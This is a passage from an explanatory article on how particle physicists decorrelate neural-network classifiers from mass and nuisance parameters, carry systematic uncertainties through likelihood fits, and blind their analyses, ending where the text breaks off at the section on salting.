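Kasieczka and Shih replaced the adversary with a formula that measures how strongly the score depends on mass. The ordinary correlation coefficient would be a poor choice because it detects only linear trends. Suppose equal numbers of background jets have masses of 90, 110 and 130 GeV, with scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. The score rises and then falls by the same amount, so the correlation coefficient is zero, even though this pattern produces a false peak.

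*DisCo Fever* uses a quantity from statistics called distance correlation. Draw three background jets at random, with masses $m$, $m'$ and $m''$ and scores $y$, $y'$ and $y''$. With angle brackets for averages over many such draws, the squared distance covariance is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{dCov}^2(m,y) ={}& \langle |m-m'|\,|y-y'| \rangle + \langle |m-m'| \rangle \langle |y-y'| \rangle \\ &- 2\,\langle |m-m'|\,|y-y''| \rangle\end{aligned}$$

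The first term is larger when two jets that differ a lot in mass also tend to differ a lot in score, and smaller when they tend to have similar scores. Together, the other terms subtract the value expected if mass and score were unrelated. If the two are independent, every average equals $\langle |m-m'| \rangle \langle |y-y'| \rangle$, so the total is (1 + 1 − 2) times that product, which is zero. Statisticians have also proved the converse, that the distance covariance is zero only if the variables are independent.

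Dividing by the same quantity for each variable with itself gives a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{dCorr}^2(m,y) = \frac{\text{dCov}^2(m,y)}{\text{dCov}(m,m)\,\text{dCov}(y,y)}$$

For the three jet masses above it is about 0.32, so it detects the peak that the ordinary coefficient misses. Physicists add it to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\text{dCorr}^2_{\text{background}}(m,y)$$

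With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training, and increasing $\lambda$ makes the classifier more independent of the chosen variable but less accurate. The penalty adds one setting and doesn't require a second network. Physicists calculate the penalty separately for each batch of training jets, and Kasieczka and Shih found that large batches of about 2,000 jets made training more stable.

They tested the penalty on simulated W bosons, copying the set-up of an earlier ATLAS comparison of methods. At any level of background rejection, it removed about as much mass dependence as an adversary did, both for a small network with hand-made inputs and for a more powerful one that took in an image of each jet. At one setting, the image network kept half of the W bosons with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only about 0.001. When the physicists required the most independence from mass, the image network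 did no better than the small one. This suggests that much of the image network's advantage had come from information related to mass.

Physicists can use the same methods to make a classifier independent of quantities other than the mass, including uncertain settings of the simulation. The same mathematics appears in research on algorithmic fairness, where the variable is a protected attribute such as a person's sex or ethnicity. As with the mass, deleting the attribute from the inputs is not enough, because other inputs, such as a postcode, may reveal it. Kasieczka and Shih suggest that their penalty could be used to address fairness and bias in decision algorithms.

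In fairness terms, a background-only penalty pushes towards equal false-positive rates, because it makes background jets equally likely to pass at every mass. Applying the penalty to signal and background together would correspond to demographic parity, under which every group receives positive decisions at the same rate. Physicists searching for a peak do not need demographic parity, because the signal clusters at one mass. They want equal false-positive rates so that they can use the background measured at one mass to predict it at another, whereas in fairness research equal rates can be the goal itself.

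### Building two independent scores

The ABCD method also needs independence, this time between the two variables that define its four regions. Physicists used to look for suitable pairs by hand. In *ABCDisCo*, Kasieczka and colleagues used the distance-correlation penalty to construct them. Their "Single DisCo" trains one network whose score is independent of an existing variable, such as mass. "Double DisCo" trains two networks at once and penalises any dependence between their scores:

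$$L = L_{\text{classification}}[f] + L_{\text{classification}}[g] + \lambda\,\text{dCorr}^2_{\text{background}}(f,g)$$

Without the penalty, both networks would learn the same best classifier. If $\lambda$ is too large, the scores become independent but useless. In a test on simulated top-quark jets, Double DisCo rejected more background than Single DisCo, with less signal in the control regions. One of Double DisCo's networks used the information in the jet mass along with much else, while the other's score showed no dependence on mass. This division worked better than using mass alone for one score and everything else for the other.

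Kasieczka and colleagues also simulated a real ATLAS search for squarks, hypothetical partners of quarks, which had used two hand-picked variables. With those variables, the ratio of signal to background was 6.3% in the signal region and 3.1% in one of the control regions. A signal of that size would make the formula overestimate the background by about 3%, hiding roughly half of the excess. Both kinds of DisCo rejected more background than the ATLAS variables and left less signal in the control regions. In this search, Double DisCo left less signal in the control regions than Single DisCo but didn't reject more background.

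CMS developed the method further in *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation*. A small distance correlation doesn't guarantee that the ABCD formula works well at the thresholds an analysis uses, so the CMS physicists added a term for the formula's own error:

$$L_{\text{non-closure}} = \left(\frac{N_A N_D - N_B N_C}{N_A N_D + N_B N_C}\right)^2$$

An event normally counts in only one region, so the counts change abruptly when it crosses a boundary. Because training needs quantities that change smoothly, CMS let events near a boundary count partly in each region. It also picked new boundaries at random for each batch, so that the networks wouldn't learn to satisfy the formula at only one pair of thresholds.

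Some early attempts satisfied the penalties in useless ways. When the penalties were too strong, events gathered in the four corners of the plane, where the formula holds but signal and background are hard to separate. When CMS applied the distance-correlation penalty only to background, very few background events scored above 0.5, and the scores of those few were clearly correlated. CMS avoided this by including signal events in the penalty, although the ABCD formula requires independence only for background. The final network classified events nearly as well as one without these constraints.

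### Use in LHC searches

In *Search for neutral long-lived particles that decay into displaced jets* (2024), ATLAS used a Single DisCo network whose score had an ordinary correlation coefficient of 0.04 with the other variable. In one validation region, the data still contained about 5% more events than the formula predicted, and ATLAS used this difference as the uncertainty on its background estimate.

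CMS first applied its extended method in *Search for top squarks in final states with many light-flavor jets*. An earlier CMS search for the same particles had found a deviation of 2.8 standard errors at a mass of 400 GeV. That deviation came mostly from the way the fit adjusted the predicted number of jets per event, which simulation models poorly. With two independent scores, the physicists could estimate the background from the data separately for each number of jets. The deviation did not reappear, but the change of method may not be the only reason, because the new search also included more types of event. CMS credits the method with making the expected limits on lighter top squarks about twice as strong.

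In the most recent example, *Search for resonant production of lepton-enriched semivisible jets in proton-proton collisions* (2026), CMS looked for a heavy particle that decays into jets containing both ordinary and invisible particles. This was the first search for a peak in a mass distribution to use two scores trained in this way. CMS tested its background estimate on a separate set of events, in which the two jets were further apart in angle than most signal jets would be. CMS found no new particle and excluded masses up to 4,700 GeV in one of the two scenarios it considered.

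### Where independence can fail

Training makes the score independent of mass only for simulated background. Suppose real background jets pass the mass-independent classifier in the first table 9% of the time between 100 and 120 GeV, and 8% elsewhere. Physicists would still predict 800 events from the sidebands but would find 900, an excess of nearly three standard errors even though there is no signal. They therefore have to repeat the test on real events, as CMS did inside the control regions of its top-squark search.

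The penalties average over all background events, while a search uses only the small fraction with the highest scores, so a correlation confined to those events barely changes the average. For their top-quark test, Kasieczka and colleagues added a second penalty calculated only from background events that scored above the median on both networks, which made the prediction more stable at tight cuts.

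A classifier made independent of one variable can also still depend on others, even closely related ones. When Shimmin and colleagues trained their adversary on the logarithm of mass divided by momentum, the score became independent of that ratio but distorted the mass distribution much more than before. Similarly, a score can be independent of mass for a mixture of backgrounds but not for each one. If the simulation has the mixture's proportions wrong, a bump can return.

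The score generally still depends on mass for signal. This doesn't harm the background estimate, but a tagger trained on 100 GeV particles may miss many at 200 GeV. Shimmin and colleagues dealt with this by giving both networks the hypothetical particle's mass as an extra input, so that a single classifier could cover a range of masses.

Making a classifier independent of mass nearly always lowers its measured performance, but some of the lost performance may not have been real. *Learning the Standard Model Manifold* (2026) tested a network designed to find unusual collisions without a predefined signal. Every method of removing the mass dependence reduced the network's best apparent sensitivity. Part of that sensitivity had come from selecting particular masses, which would have made the background estimate unreliable in a real search for a peak.

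## Carrying systematic uncertainties through to the result

Scale factors, control regions and decorrelation all leave some uncertainty. A scale factor has its own error, a background prediction may be off by 5%, and nobody knows the energy of a jet exactly. Physicists have to include all of these uncertainties in the error bar on the number they publish.

### Shifting the inputs

Suppose physicists know the energy scale of their jets to within 2%, so all the measured energies could be 2% too high or too low. To see how this affects the result, they raise the energy of every simulated jet by 2% and run the events through the network again. If 100 background events passed the threshold before and 106 pass now, the shift adds 6 events. They then lower the original energies by 2% and might count 95 events.

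Physicists also have to recompute everything that depends on the jet energies, such as masses and missing momentum. Otherwise the network would receive impossible events, with a jet's energy raised but the mass calculated from it unchanged.

Physicists keep the network frozen instead of retraining it on the shifted events. Real collisions will go through this particular network, so physicists need to know how many events it would accept if the simulated energies were wrong. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) points out, however, that a frozen network is the best classifier only for the energy scale used in training, so the analysis loses some sensitivity if the true scale is different.

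### The likelihood and profiling

Analysts usually sort events into bins of the network's score and compare the count in each bin with a prediction. They describe the energy scale by a nuisance parameter $\theta$, measured in standard deviations. The original simulation has $\theta = 0$, the two shifted versions have $\theta = \pm 1$, and interpolation gives a prediction for any other value. With one such parameter for each source of uncertainty, the likelihood is

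$$L(\mu,\theta) = \prod_i \text{Poisson}\big(n_i \mid \mu\, s_i(\theta) + b_i(\theta)\big)\,\prod_j C_j(\theta_j)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of events observed in bin $i$, $s_i$ and $b_i$ are the predicted signal and background, and $\mu$ is the signal strength. The Poisson term is the probability of counting $n_i$ events given the prediction. Each $C_j$ is a constraint term, usually a bell curve of width 1, which lowers the likelihood for values of $\theta_j$ that earlier measurements make less plausible.

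Analysts need $\theta$ only to estimate $\mu$, so they profile it. For each value of $\mu$, a fit finds the $\theta$ that maximizes the likelihood $L$. The 68% confidence interval contains every $\mu$ for which the resulting $-2\ln L$ is within 1 of its minimum.

Suppose there is one bin, with an expected background of 100 events and a signal of 30, and the analysts count 130. A background of 100 fluctuates by about 10, so the excess is 3.0 standard deviations. Now suppose the background prediction is also uncertain by 10%, or 10 events. If there is no signal, $-2\ln L$ exceeds its lowest value by approximately

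$$\frac{(130 - 100 - 10\,\theta)^2}{100} + \theta^2$$

At $\theta = 0$ this is 9, and its square root is the original 3.0. But the fit can lower the total by raising the background. At $\theta = 1.5$ the background is 115, the first term falls to 2.25, and the penalty for moving $\theta$ is also 2.25. The total is then 4.5, which corresponds to 2.1 standard deviations. Adding the two errors in quadrature gives the same answer, $30/\sqrt{100 + 10^2} = 2.1$.

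More data barely helps if the background uncertainty stays at 10%. With ten times as many events, the excess would be 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 9.5 if the background were known exactly. No amount of data can raise it above 3.0, because the signal is 30% of the background, which is three times the uncertainty.

Adding a second bin can raise the significance considerably. Suppose it contains 1,000 background events and no signal, and the same $\theta$ moves the predictions in both bins by 10%. The count in the second bin fluctuates by only about 3%, so it constrains $\theta$, and the significance in the original example rises from 2.1 to 2.9. The second bin is in effect a control region. The improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the two bins share one source of error. If their errors are unrelated, the significance stays at 2.1.

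Real fits have many more parameters. *Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings for binned-likelihood analyses* (2025) uses part of the CMS Collaboration's measurement of Higgs bosons decaying to tau leptons. For one type of decay and one year of data, the uncertainty model had 224 nuisance parameters, of which 127 were experimental, 50 were theoretical and 47 came from the limited number of events available to make the predictions. None of these parameters described the network, which CMS treats as a fixed function once training ends.

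### More accurate taggers can be less certain

Physicists can also use input shifts to compare taggers before anyone has measured a scale factor. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) does this for six taggers that distinguish top-quark jets from jets started by light quarks and gluons. The table gives their background rejection at a threshold that keeps half of the top jets.

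| Tagger | Input | Background rejection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | image of the jet | 18 |
| EFN | particles, weighted by momentum | 24 |
| hlDNN | 15 hand-made quantities | 47 |
| DNN | list of particles | 73 |
| PFN | set of particles | 93 |
| ParticleNet | graph linking nearby particles | 156 |

The physicists altered the individual particles in each simulated jet. They deleted some tracks at random to represent errors in how often the detector finds real tracks or records false ones. They scaled the calorimeter energies up and down, and added random noise to energies and positions. For theoretical uncertainties, they compared simulations that differ in how they model quarks and gluons radiating and turning into particles. They also doubled and halved the arbitrary energy scales used in the calculations.

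The theoretical uncertainties were larger than the experimental ones for every tagger. Among the five taggers that use individual particles, those with higher rejection generally had larger uncertainties. ResNet50 was the exception, with poor rejection and a large uncertainty. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (Greif, 2026), a thesis that retells the study, suggests why the EFN had the smallest uncertainty. The EFN's design gives little weight to low-momentum particles, so it can't use the faint radiation that differs most between generators. ParticleNet can use this radiation, which evidently helps to identify top jets.

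ATLAS calls the correlation strong, but without ResNet50 it rests on four taggers. Greif cites newer results that show the same trade-off for many other top taggers, so the pattern is probably real for top tagging. It does not always hold for other tasks. When ATLAS changed the generator for its b-jet taggers, the much more complex GN2 generally varied no more than its predecessor.

These uncertainties relied on simplifying assumptions, so the physicists checked them against a scale factor measured in real top-quark events, which they could do only for the hlDNN. They converted its uncertainties into uncertainties on the efficiency for top jets, and treated the total as an upper limit on how far simulation could be from data. For jets between 350 and 1,000 GeV, the measured scale factor differed from 1 by less than this limit in every momentum range. It was always below 1, meaning real top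 jets passed less often than simulated ones.

This is good evidence that the limit was not too small for the hlDNN, but a limit that was too large would have passed too. The check also provides little evidence about ParticleNet, whose uncertainty matters most to the comparison.

Whether the more accurate tagger is worth using depends on the amount of data. Suppose one tagger admits 100 background events, known to 10%, and a more accurate one admits 50, known to 40%, while both keep 30 signal events. The first gives a significance of 2.1 and the second 1.4. With a tenth of the data, statistical fluctuations matter more, and the second is slightly better, at 1.0 against 0.9. Greif reports that LHC physicists have generally preferred higher rejection, but expects that some precision measurements would do better with a more robust tagger.

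A scale factor corrects the predicted efficiency, but it doesn't make the tagger perform better on real jets. ATLAS therefore warns that some of the improvement seen in simulation may disappear when the tagger is used on real data.

### Training with the uncertainties in mind

Ordinary training teaches a network to separate signal from background in the nominal simulation. Dorigo and de Castro Manzano (2020), in *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics*, explain that this goal differs from that of the analysis once nuisance parameters matter. A network can separate the two classes very well while relying on the things physicists know least well.

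One solution is to give the network the nuisance parameter as an extra input. Physicists simulate events at many values of the energy scale $z$ and train on the events together with their values of $z$. With equal amounts of signal and background, the ideal network learns

$$s(x,z) = \frac{p(x\mid z,\text{signal})}{p(x\mid z,\text{signal}) + p(x\mid z,\text{background})}$$

which is the best classifier at every energy scale. Nobody knows the true $z$ in real data, so the analysts leave it free in the fit. For each trial value, they recompute the scores of all the events, real and simulated, and profile $z$ like any other nuisance parameter.

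Decorrelation instead makes the score depend on $z$ as little as possible. *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (2021) compared the two approaches on an artificial example and on simulated Higgs bosons decaying to tau leptons. The network that received $z$ did better than both the decorrelated network and one trained without regard to the uncertainty. *Uncertainty Mitigation with ML And A Cautionary Tale* (Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson, 2022) describes the artificial example as an extreme case, where a network could become fully independent of $z$ only by losing all ability to classify. These tests used a single nuisance parameter, though the method should extend to several. Decorrelation keeps the analysis simpler and can still improve a search that only counts events above a threshold, as it did in the mass-tagging test with a 50% background uncertainty.

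A second solution is to train the network directly for a small final error bar. INFERNO, a method that Pablo de Castro and Tommaso Dorigo published in 2019, does this, and so does the CMS method. Both use the Fisher information, a matrix $F$ that describes how sharply the likelihood peaks in each parameter. The expected error on the signal strength is

$$\Delta\mu = \sqrt{(F^{-1})_{\mu\mu}}$$

For the one-bin example, with 100 background events, 30 signal events and a 10% background uncertainty, the matrix evaluated at $\mu = 0$ is

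$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta\mu = \sqrt{2/9} \approx 0.47$$

A signal strength of 1 is therefore 2.1 standard errors from zero, as before. If the background were known exactly, only the 9 would remain and the error would be 0.33. The off-diagonal 3s reflect the difficulty of telling extra signal from extra background. A network can reduce $\Delta\mu$ by sorting the signal and the uncertain part of the background into different bins.

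A small change in the network usually leaves every event in its bin, so the histogram provides no gradient for training. INFERNO replaces the histogram with a smooth approximation in which an event can belong partly to several bins. *Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings for binned-likelihood analyses* keeps the true histogram and substitutes an artificial gradient that can push events across the bin edges. The CMS physicists first trained the network in the ordinary way for 300 steps. Without a suitable start, an earlier version of the method tended to squeeze nearly all events into a few bins.

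They then trained with 86 of the 224 nuisance parameters, mostly those that change the shape of the score distribution. If an uncertainty scales every bin by the same factor, the network can't reduce it by moving events between bins. In a simplified test with one signal and one background class, the expected error on $\mu$ fell by 25%, from about 0.61 to 0.46. The statistical part rose slightly, from 0.29 to about 0.30, because the network separated the classes slightly less well, but the systematic part fell much more. The largest single contribution, from a correction to simulated Z bosons, fell by nearly 60%. The new network relied less on a mass variable in which these events look much like Higgs bosons.

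In the full version with seven classes, the error fell by 12% for Higgs bosons produced by gluon fusion and by 16% for those produced by W or Z boson fusion. Most of the second error was statistical, and that part fell from about 0.80 to 0.69, so the improvement had little to do with systematic uncertainties. The statistical part had been larger under ordinary training because that training optimized for separating all seven classes, while the measurement needed precision on only two.

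All of these gains are predicted from a model of the data, without a fit to the real counts. CMS also warns that the method needs a better uncertainty model than usual. Suppose the simulation has an unnoticed fault, and an unrelated uncertainty happens to be large enough to cover the resulting error. The trained network may make the measurement rely on events where that uncertainty is small but the fault is just as large, and the error bar will then be too small to cover the error.

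### Putting the network's output into the likelihood

A poor network doesn't bias a binned analysis as long as the predicted counts are right. This protection doesn't apply to neural simulation-based inference, where the network's output enters the likelihood directly. ATLAS developed a full version of this method in *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024).

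The test case was an off-shell Higgs boson, one far heavier than its usual mass of 125 GeV, decaying through two Z bosons to four leptons. Other processes produce the same particles and interfere quantum mechanically with the Higgs process. Part of the prediction therefore grows as the signal strength $\mu$ and part as $\sqrt{\mu}$, so which events are most informative depends on $\mu$. No single score is best for every value of $\mu$, and a histogram of one score loses information.

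ATLAS instead estimates a likelihood ratio for every event, $r(x) = s(x)/(1-s(x))$, from a classifier's output $s$, just as physicists do when they reweight simulated events. In the simpler case without interference, with $\nu_S$ and $\nu_B$ expected signal and background events, each event contributes

$$\frac{p(x\mid\mu)}{p(x\mid\mu=0)} = \frac{\mu\,\nu_S\,r(x) + \nu_B}{\mu\,\nu_S + \nu_B}$$

and the analysts multiply these ratios over all the events. With interference, they combine the outputs of several classifiers, one for each process, in a similar formula. The dependence on $\mu$ comes from theory, so the networks don't have to learn it.

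Small errors in the network's output can now bias the measured signal strength if they repeat across many similar events. If the correct output for an event is 0.90 and the network gives 0.95, the ratio becomes 19 instead of 9. In a histogram, the same error might leave the event in the same bin.

ATLAS therefore trained many networks on randomly resampled versions of the training data and averaged them. The spread among the networks indicates how much the limited training sample matters. The spread can miss errors that all the networks share, such as Greif's example of networks that are all too small to represent the right function.

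Physicists check for such errors in other ways. They use the estimated ratios to reweight one simulated sample and see whether it then matches another. They check whether the outputs are correct as probabilities, so that about 70% of events with an output near 0.7 come from the first sample. They also have to test the whole procedure on simulated data with different values of $\mu$, because several classifiers that each look accurate might still give a wrong result when combined.

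The last safeguard is the Neyman construction, which doesn't assume that the estimated likelihood is exact. For each possible $\mu$, physicists simulate the entire experiment many times, apply the networks to each simulated dataset, and record how the final test statistic varies. The confidence interval includes every $\mu$ for which the value seen in the real data would not be unusual. Inaccurate networks make the interval wider than necessary, but it still contains the true value as often as it should. This guarantee holds only if the simulated experiments resemble the real one, apart from differences that the nuisance parameters describe. ATLAS demonstrated the method on simulated data.

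### Testing whether the intervals are right

A 68% interval should contain the true value in 68% of repeated experiments. The fraction that actually contain it is called the interval's coverage. Physicists can measure coverage in simulated experiments, called pseudo-experiments, because they set the true value themselves.

The Fair Universe challenge, a 2024 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, scored methods in this way. *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) describes the task. Entrants received 280 million simulated collisions, each with 28 features and a label, and had to measure the strength of a signal from Higgs bosons decaying to tau leptons. Their programs then analysed unlabelled pseudo-experiments, each with a hidden signal strength between 0.1 and 3, and had to return a 68.27% interval for that strength.

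The organisers also shifted the test data by unknown amounts. He, Krause and Wang (2026), in *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties*, give the typical sizes:

| Nuisance parameter | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Energy scale of the tau lepton | 1% |
| Energy scale of jets | 1% |
| Extra noise in the missing momentum | random, from a log-normal distribution |
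| Total background | 0.1% |
| Background from top-quark pairs | 2% |
| Background from pairs of W or Z bosons | 25% |

Before any selection, even a 0.1% shift in the background is about as large as the entire predicted signal, because the main background, Z bosons decaying to tau leptons, is a thousand times as common as the signal (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025, *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge*).

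For a method with average interval width $w$ and coverage $c$, the score was

$$\text{score} = -\ln\big[(w + 0.01)\,f(c)\big]$$

Narrower intervals score higher, but only if their coverage, the fraction that contain the true value, is close to 68.27%. The penalty $f(c)$ equals 1 when the coverage is within two standard errors of that target, which for 100 pseudo-experiments means between about 59% and 78%, and rises steeply outside that range. At four standard errors from the target, $f$ is 17 if the coverage is too low and 9 if it is too high. The organisers penalised low coverage more heavily because particle physicists consider an error bar that is too small worse than one that is too large.

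Two entries tied for first place. A team from the Institute for High Energy Physics in Vienna built an unbinned likelihood, much as ATLAS did. One network estimated the probability of each of the four processes, and others learned how the distributions change with the nuisance parameters. The team divided the events into six groups, two rich in signal and four used mainly to constrain the nuisance parameters. Ibrahim Elsharkawy of the University of Illinois trained normalising flows (invertible networks that model probability distributions) on data with many shifts and used the resulting scores in a binned likelihood.

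In the public phase, with 10 sets of 100 pseudo-experiments, the two entries scored 0.88 and 0.82. In the final, with 1,000 sets, both scored −0.58, and the organisers could not reliably separate them. The scores probably fell partly because the penalty for coverage errors becomes stricter as the number of pseudo-experiments grows. With 100,000 pseudo-experiments, the standard error on the coverage is only about 0.15 percentage points, so even a small error in coverage incurs a large penalty.

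He and colleagues later reached competitive coverage and interval widths on the same data with a different approach. They trained a network on 100 random combinations of shifts in each pass through the data, so that its scores would depend little on any of the shifts, and profiled the nuisance parameters afterwards. So the challenge does not clearly show whether a network should use the nuisance parameters or ignore them.

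The challenge shows that quite different methods can handle six simultaneous shifts, but the conditions were favourable. Entrants had a program that could produce training data with any combination of the shifts, and they knew how likely each shift was. Benato and colleagues call such shifts "known unknowns" and acknowledge that the challenge didn't test unexpected errors. Entrants also knew that the signal strength never exceeded 3, so they could cut their intervals off there, which physicists could not do in a real measurement.

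### When the uncertainty is the difference between two generators

An energy scale has a true value, which physicists have measured to a known accuracy, and they can simulate events for any value it might have. Many theoretical uncertainties have none of these properties. For example, to estimate the uncertainty in how quarks turn into hadrons, physicists often run two simulation programs, such as Pythia and Herwig, and treat the difference between their results as one standard deviation.

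One option is to train a network to ignore that difference. Ghosh and Nachman (2021) tested this in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*. They trained one network on Pythia events to distinguish W boson jets from ordinary quark and gluon jets. They trained a second on events from both Pythia and Herwig, against an adversary trained to predict from the network's score which generator a jet came from.

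At a threshold that kept 10% of the W jets, the first network's background rejection differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig. The second network's differed by only about 20%, which would have halved the stated uncertainty. But Ghosh and Nachman had kept a third generator, Sherpa, out of the training, and the difference between Pythia and Sherpa was nearly the same for both networks.

Suppose the true rejection is 30% lower than Pythia predicts. An uncertainty of 40% covers this error, but one of 20% doesn't. Adversarial training had taught the second network to avoid features on which Pythia and Herwig differ, but the network could still use features that both generators get wrong in the same way. It also rejected less background, so the physicists would have accepted worse performance in exchange for an error bar that was too small.

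The problem extends beyond pairs of generators. Theorists calculate many collision rates as a series and stop after the first few terms. The truncated result depends on arbitrary energy scales, which physicists usually vary by factors of two to estimate the error. Ghosh and Nachman used a first-order calculation of single top-quark production as the prediction and a second-order calculation as a stand-in for the truth. Adversarial training cut the network's sensitivity to one of these scales by at least half and roughly halved its background rejection, but the gap between the two calculations stayed the same or grew.

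Adding Sherpa to the training would not solve the problem, because some other generator, or nature itself, would always be outside the set. Physicists often lack even a third generator to check against. Ghosh and Nachman therefore advise that, until physicists know the full set of underlying parameters, they should not train a network to ignore such uncertainties. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend uncertainty-aware training for detector calibration, where physicists can simulate every possible value of the error.

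The warning extends to other kinds of uncertainty-aware training. Of the 20 nuisance parameters with the largest impact in *Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings for binned-likelihood analyses*, five describe the theory of Higgs production. Any improvement from reducing the impact of those five is less secure than the improvement from the Z boson correction, which CMS derived from real data.

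Profiling has the same weakness even if the network ignores nothing. The likelihood needs a constraint term for each nuisance parameter, but two generators are not random draws from a population, so using a bell curve of width 1 as the constraint is only a convention. The fit also depends on how an error in one bin relates to an error in another, and in the two-bin example this relation made the difference between 2.1 and 2.9 standard deviations. *Theory Uncertainties in the Extraction of $\alpha_s$ from Drell-Yan* (2025), on measuring the strength of the strong force from the momentum of Z bosons, argues that varying the arbitrary scales gives no valid information about such relations. Analysts have to assume them, and if the measurement depends on the shape of a distribution, the assumption can determine the size of the error bar.

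*Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) proposes replacing the scale variations with parameters for the unknown parts of the calculation, which have true values that nobody has yet worked out. A parameter shared by two predictions would shift both together, while separate parameters would vary independently, as with an energy scale. This could make estimates of the error from truncating a series much more reliable. It doesn't help with the choice between Pythia's and Herwig's models of how quarks turn into particles, because physicists have no series for that process whose missing terms they could list.

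## Blinding the analysis

Analysts make many choices, such as where a control region ends or which generators to compare. If they can see how each choice changes the result, they may unintentionally steer it towards the answer they expect. Physicists therefore often hide the result from themselves until they have fixed the method, a practice called blinding.

### Stopping when the answer looks right

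Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100, but an earlier experiment published 105. A new team's analysis contains two mistakes, one that raises the result by 5 and one that lowers it by 5, so the team first gets 100. Because that looks too low, the team searches for mistakes, finds the one that lowers the result and corrects it. The result is now 105, which matches the earlier experiment, so the team stops searching and publishes. Everyone acted honestly and the correction was right, but the published value is wrong and seems to confirm the earlier error.

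Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2005), call this "stopping bias" and think it is probably the most common bias that experimenters introduce in their field. Physicists can't estimate its size and include it in the error bar, so they have to prevent it.

The classic suspected case is the speed of light. Four measurements made between 1930 and 1940 agreed with one another but were about 17 km/s below the modern value. Klein and Roodman also examined measurements of four other quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. If the measurements had scattered around a reference value as their error bars implied, chi-squared would have been about 83. It was 131 relative to the averages published before each measurement and 250 relative to the averages accepted in 2004, so the measurements agreed better with what physicists already believed than with the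 later values. This is only weak evidence that the analysts' expectations were to blame, because Klein and Roodman chose the four quantities themselves and, as they point out, experiments using similar techniques can share an unnoticed error.

Analysts can also bias a result through their choice of cuts. A cut often works about equally well over a wide range of values, and someone who can see the final count may pick the value that happens to give the largest signal. Suppose 2,500 background events go through ten cuts, each of which should keep 90% of them. About 872 should survive. If the analysts' choices make each cut keep just 1% more events than it should, about 963 survive, and the excess in standard errors is

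$$(1.01^{10} - 1)\times\sqrt{2{,}500 \times 0.9^{10}} \approx 3.1$$

with no signal at all. Klein and Roodman, who give this example, concede that a bias of 1% per cut is hard to reach without determined tuning or a lucky fluctuation to start from.

The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to adopt blinding in a 2015 essay in *Nature*. A passage quoted by Inside Higher Ed lists motives that distort conclusions, including the desire to refute competitors and to avoid publishing odd results. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that many published findings fail to replicate, and that more are statistically significant than their sample sizes make plausible. He attributes much of this to confirmation bias. He thinks particle physicists happened to notice the problem and decided to address it, though they were not unusually prone to it.

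### Hiding the signal region

The simplest form of blinding hides the events where the signal would appear. Klein and Roodman trace its modern use to E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory that searched for kaons decaying into a muon and an electron. The two particles from such a decay should have a combined mass equal to the kaon's and almost no total momentum sideways to the beam. The physicists drew a box around these values and hid every event inside it. They tuned their selection cuts on events with more sideways momentum and opened the box only when the cuts were final. They found no events inside, so they set an upper limit on how often the decay occurs.

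If the physicists had seen an event near the edge of the box while choosing the cuts, they could easily have found a reason to remove it, because almost any event looks unusual in some way if someone examines it closely enough.

This method requires physicists to know where the signal would appear and to predict the background from events elsewhere. Klein and Roodman advise hiding a somewhat larger region than the signal should occupy, because analysts can only shrink it later. In a search that uses a classifier, analysts can hide the events with high scores. ATLAS physicists did this when they checked their network's inputs using only events that scored below 0.5.

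### Adding a secret offset

If the result is a single precise number, analysts can look at all of the data while a computer disguises the answer. KTeV, an experiment on kaons, was the first to do this. Its fit reported

$$\text{hidden value} = \pm 1 \times \text{true value} + C$$

where a program chose both the sign and the constant $C$ at random. If the measured value is 20, the sign is negative and $C$ is 35, the analysts see 15. If a correction then raises the value to 22, they see 13 and cannot tell which way the result really moved. KTeV had to reveal the sign early to evaluate its systematic uncertainties, but kept $C$ secret until a week before announcing the result.

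The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab also hid its answer in the hardware. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. As muons circle in a magnetic field, their spin rotates relative to their direction of motion, and the rate at which detectors record high-energy positrons from muon decays rises and falls at the same frequency. Physicists use this frequency and the strength of the field to calculate the muon's magnetic anomaly, which theorists can also predict. An earlier measurement at Brookhaven had differed from the prediction by about 3.5 standard deviations, so the analysts knew two values they might have steered their result towards.

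The measured frequency depends on the clock that times the positrons. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiment shifted this clock from its nominal 40 MHz to a secret frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. This range is 50 parts per million wide, about 400 times the final error on the anomaly.

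Five teams analysed the data independently, each with a further secret offset in its software. Without separate offsets, a team might have searched for mistakes only until it agreed with the others. After independent reviewers had checked the finished analyses, the teams switched to a common offset, which was still secret. They could then compare their results and investigate any disagreement without knowing the answer.

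Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) announced the final result in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*. The experiment's two earlier results, from less data, had both confirmed the Brookhaven value. Blinding makes that agreement more convincing, because the analysts could not have aimed for it.

### Mixing in fake events

Neither method works well when a search counts a few events and its detector produces unexpected noise. Analysts need to look at the events to recognise the noise, and no simple offset can disguise a count. Some experiments therefore use salting, which means mixing an unknown number of artificial signal events into the data.

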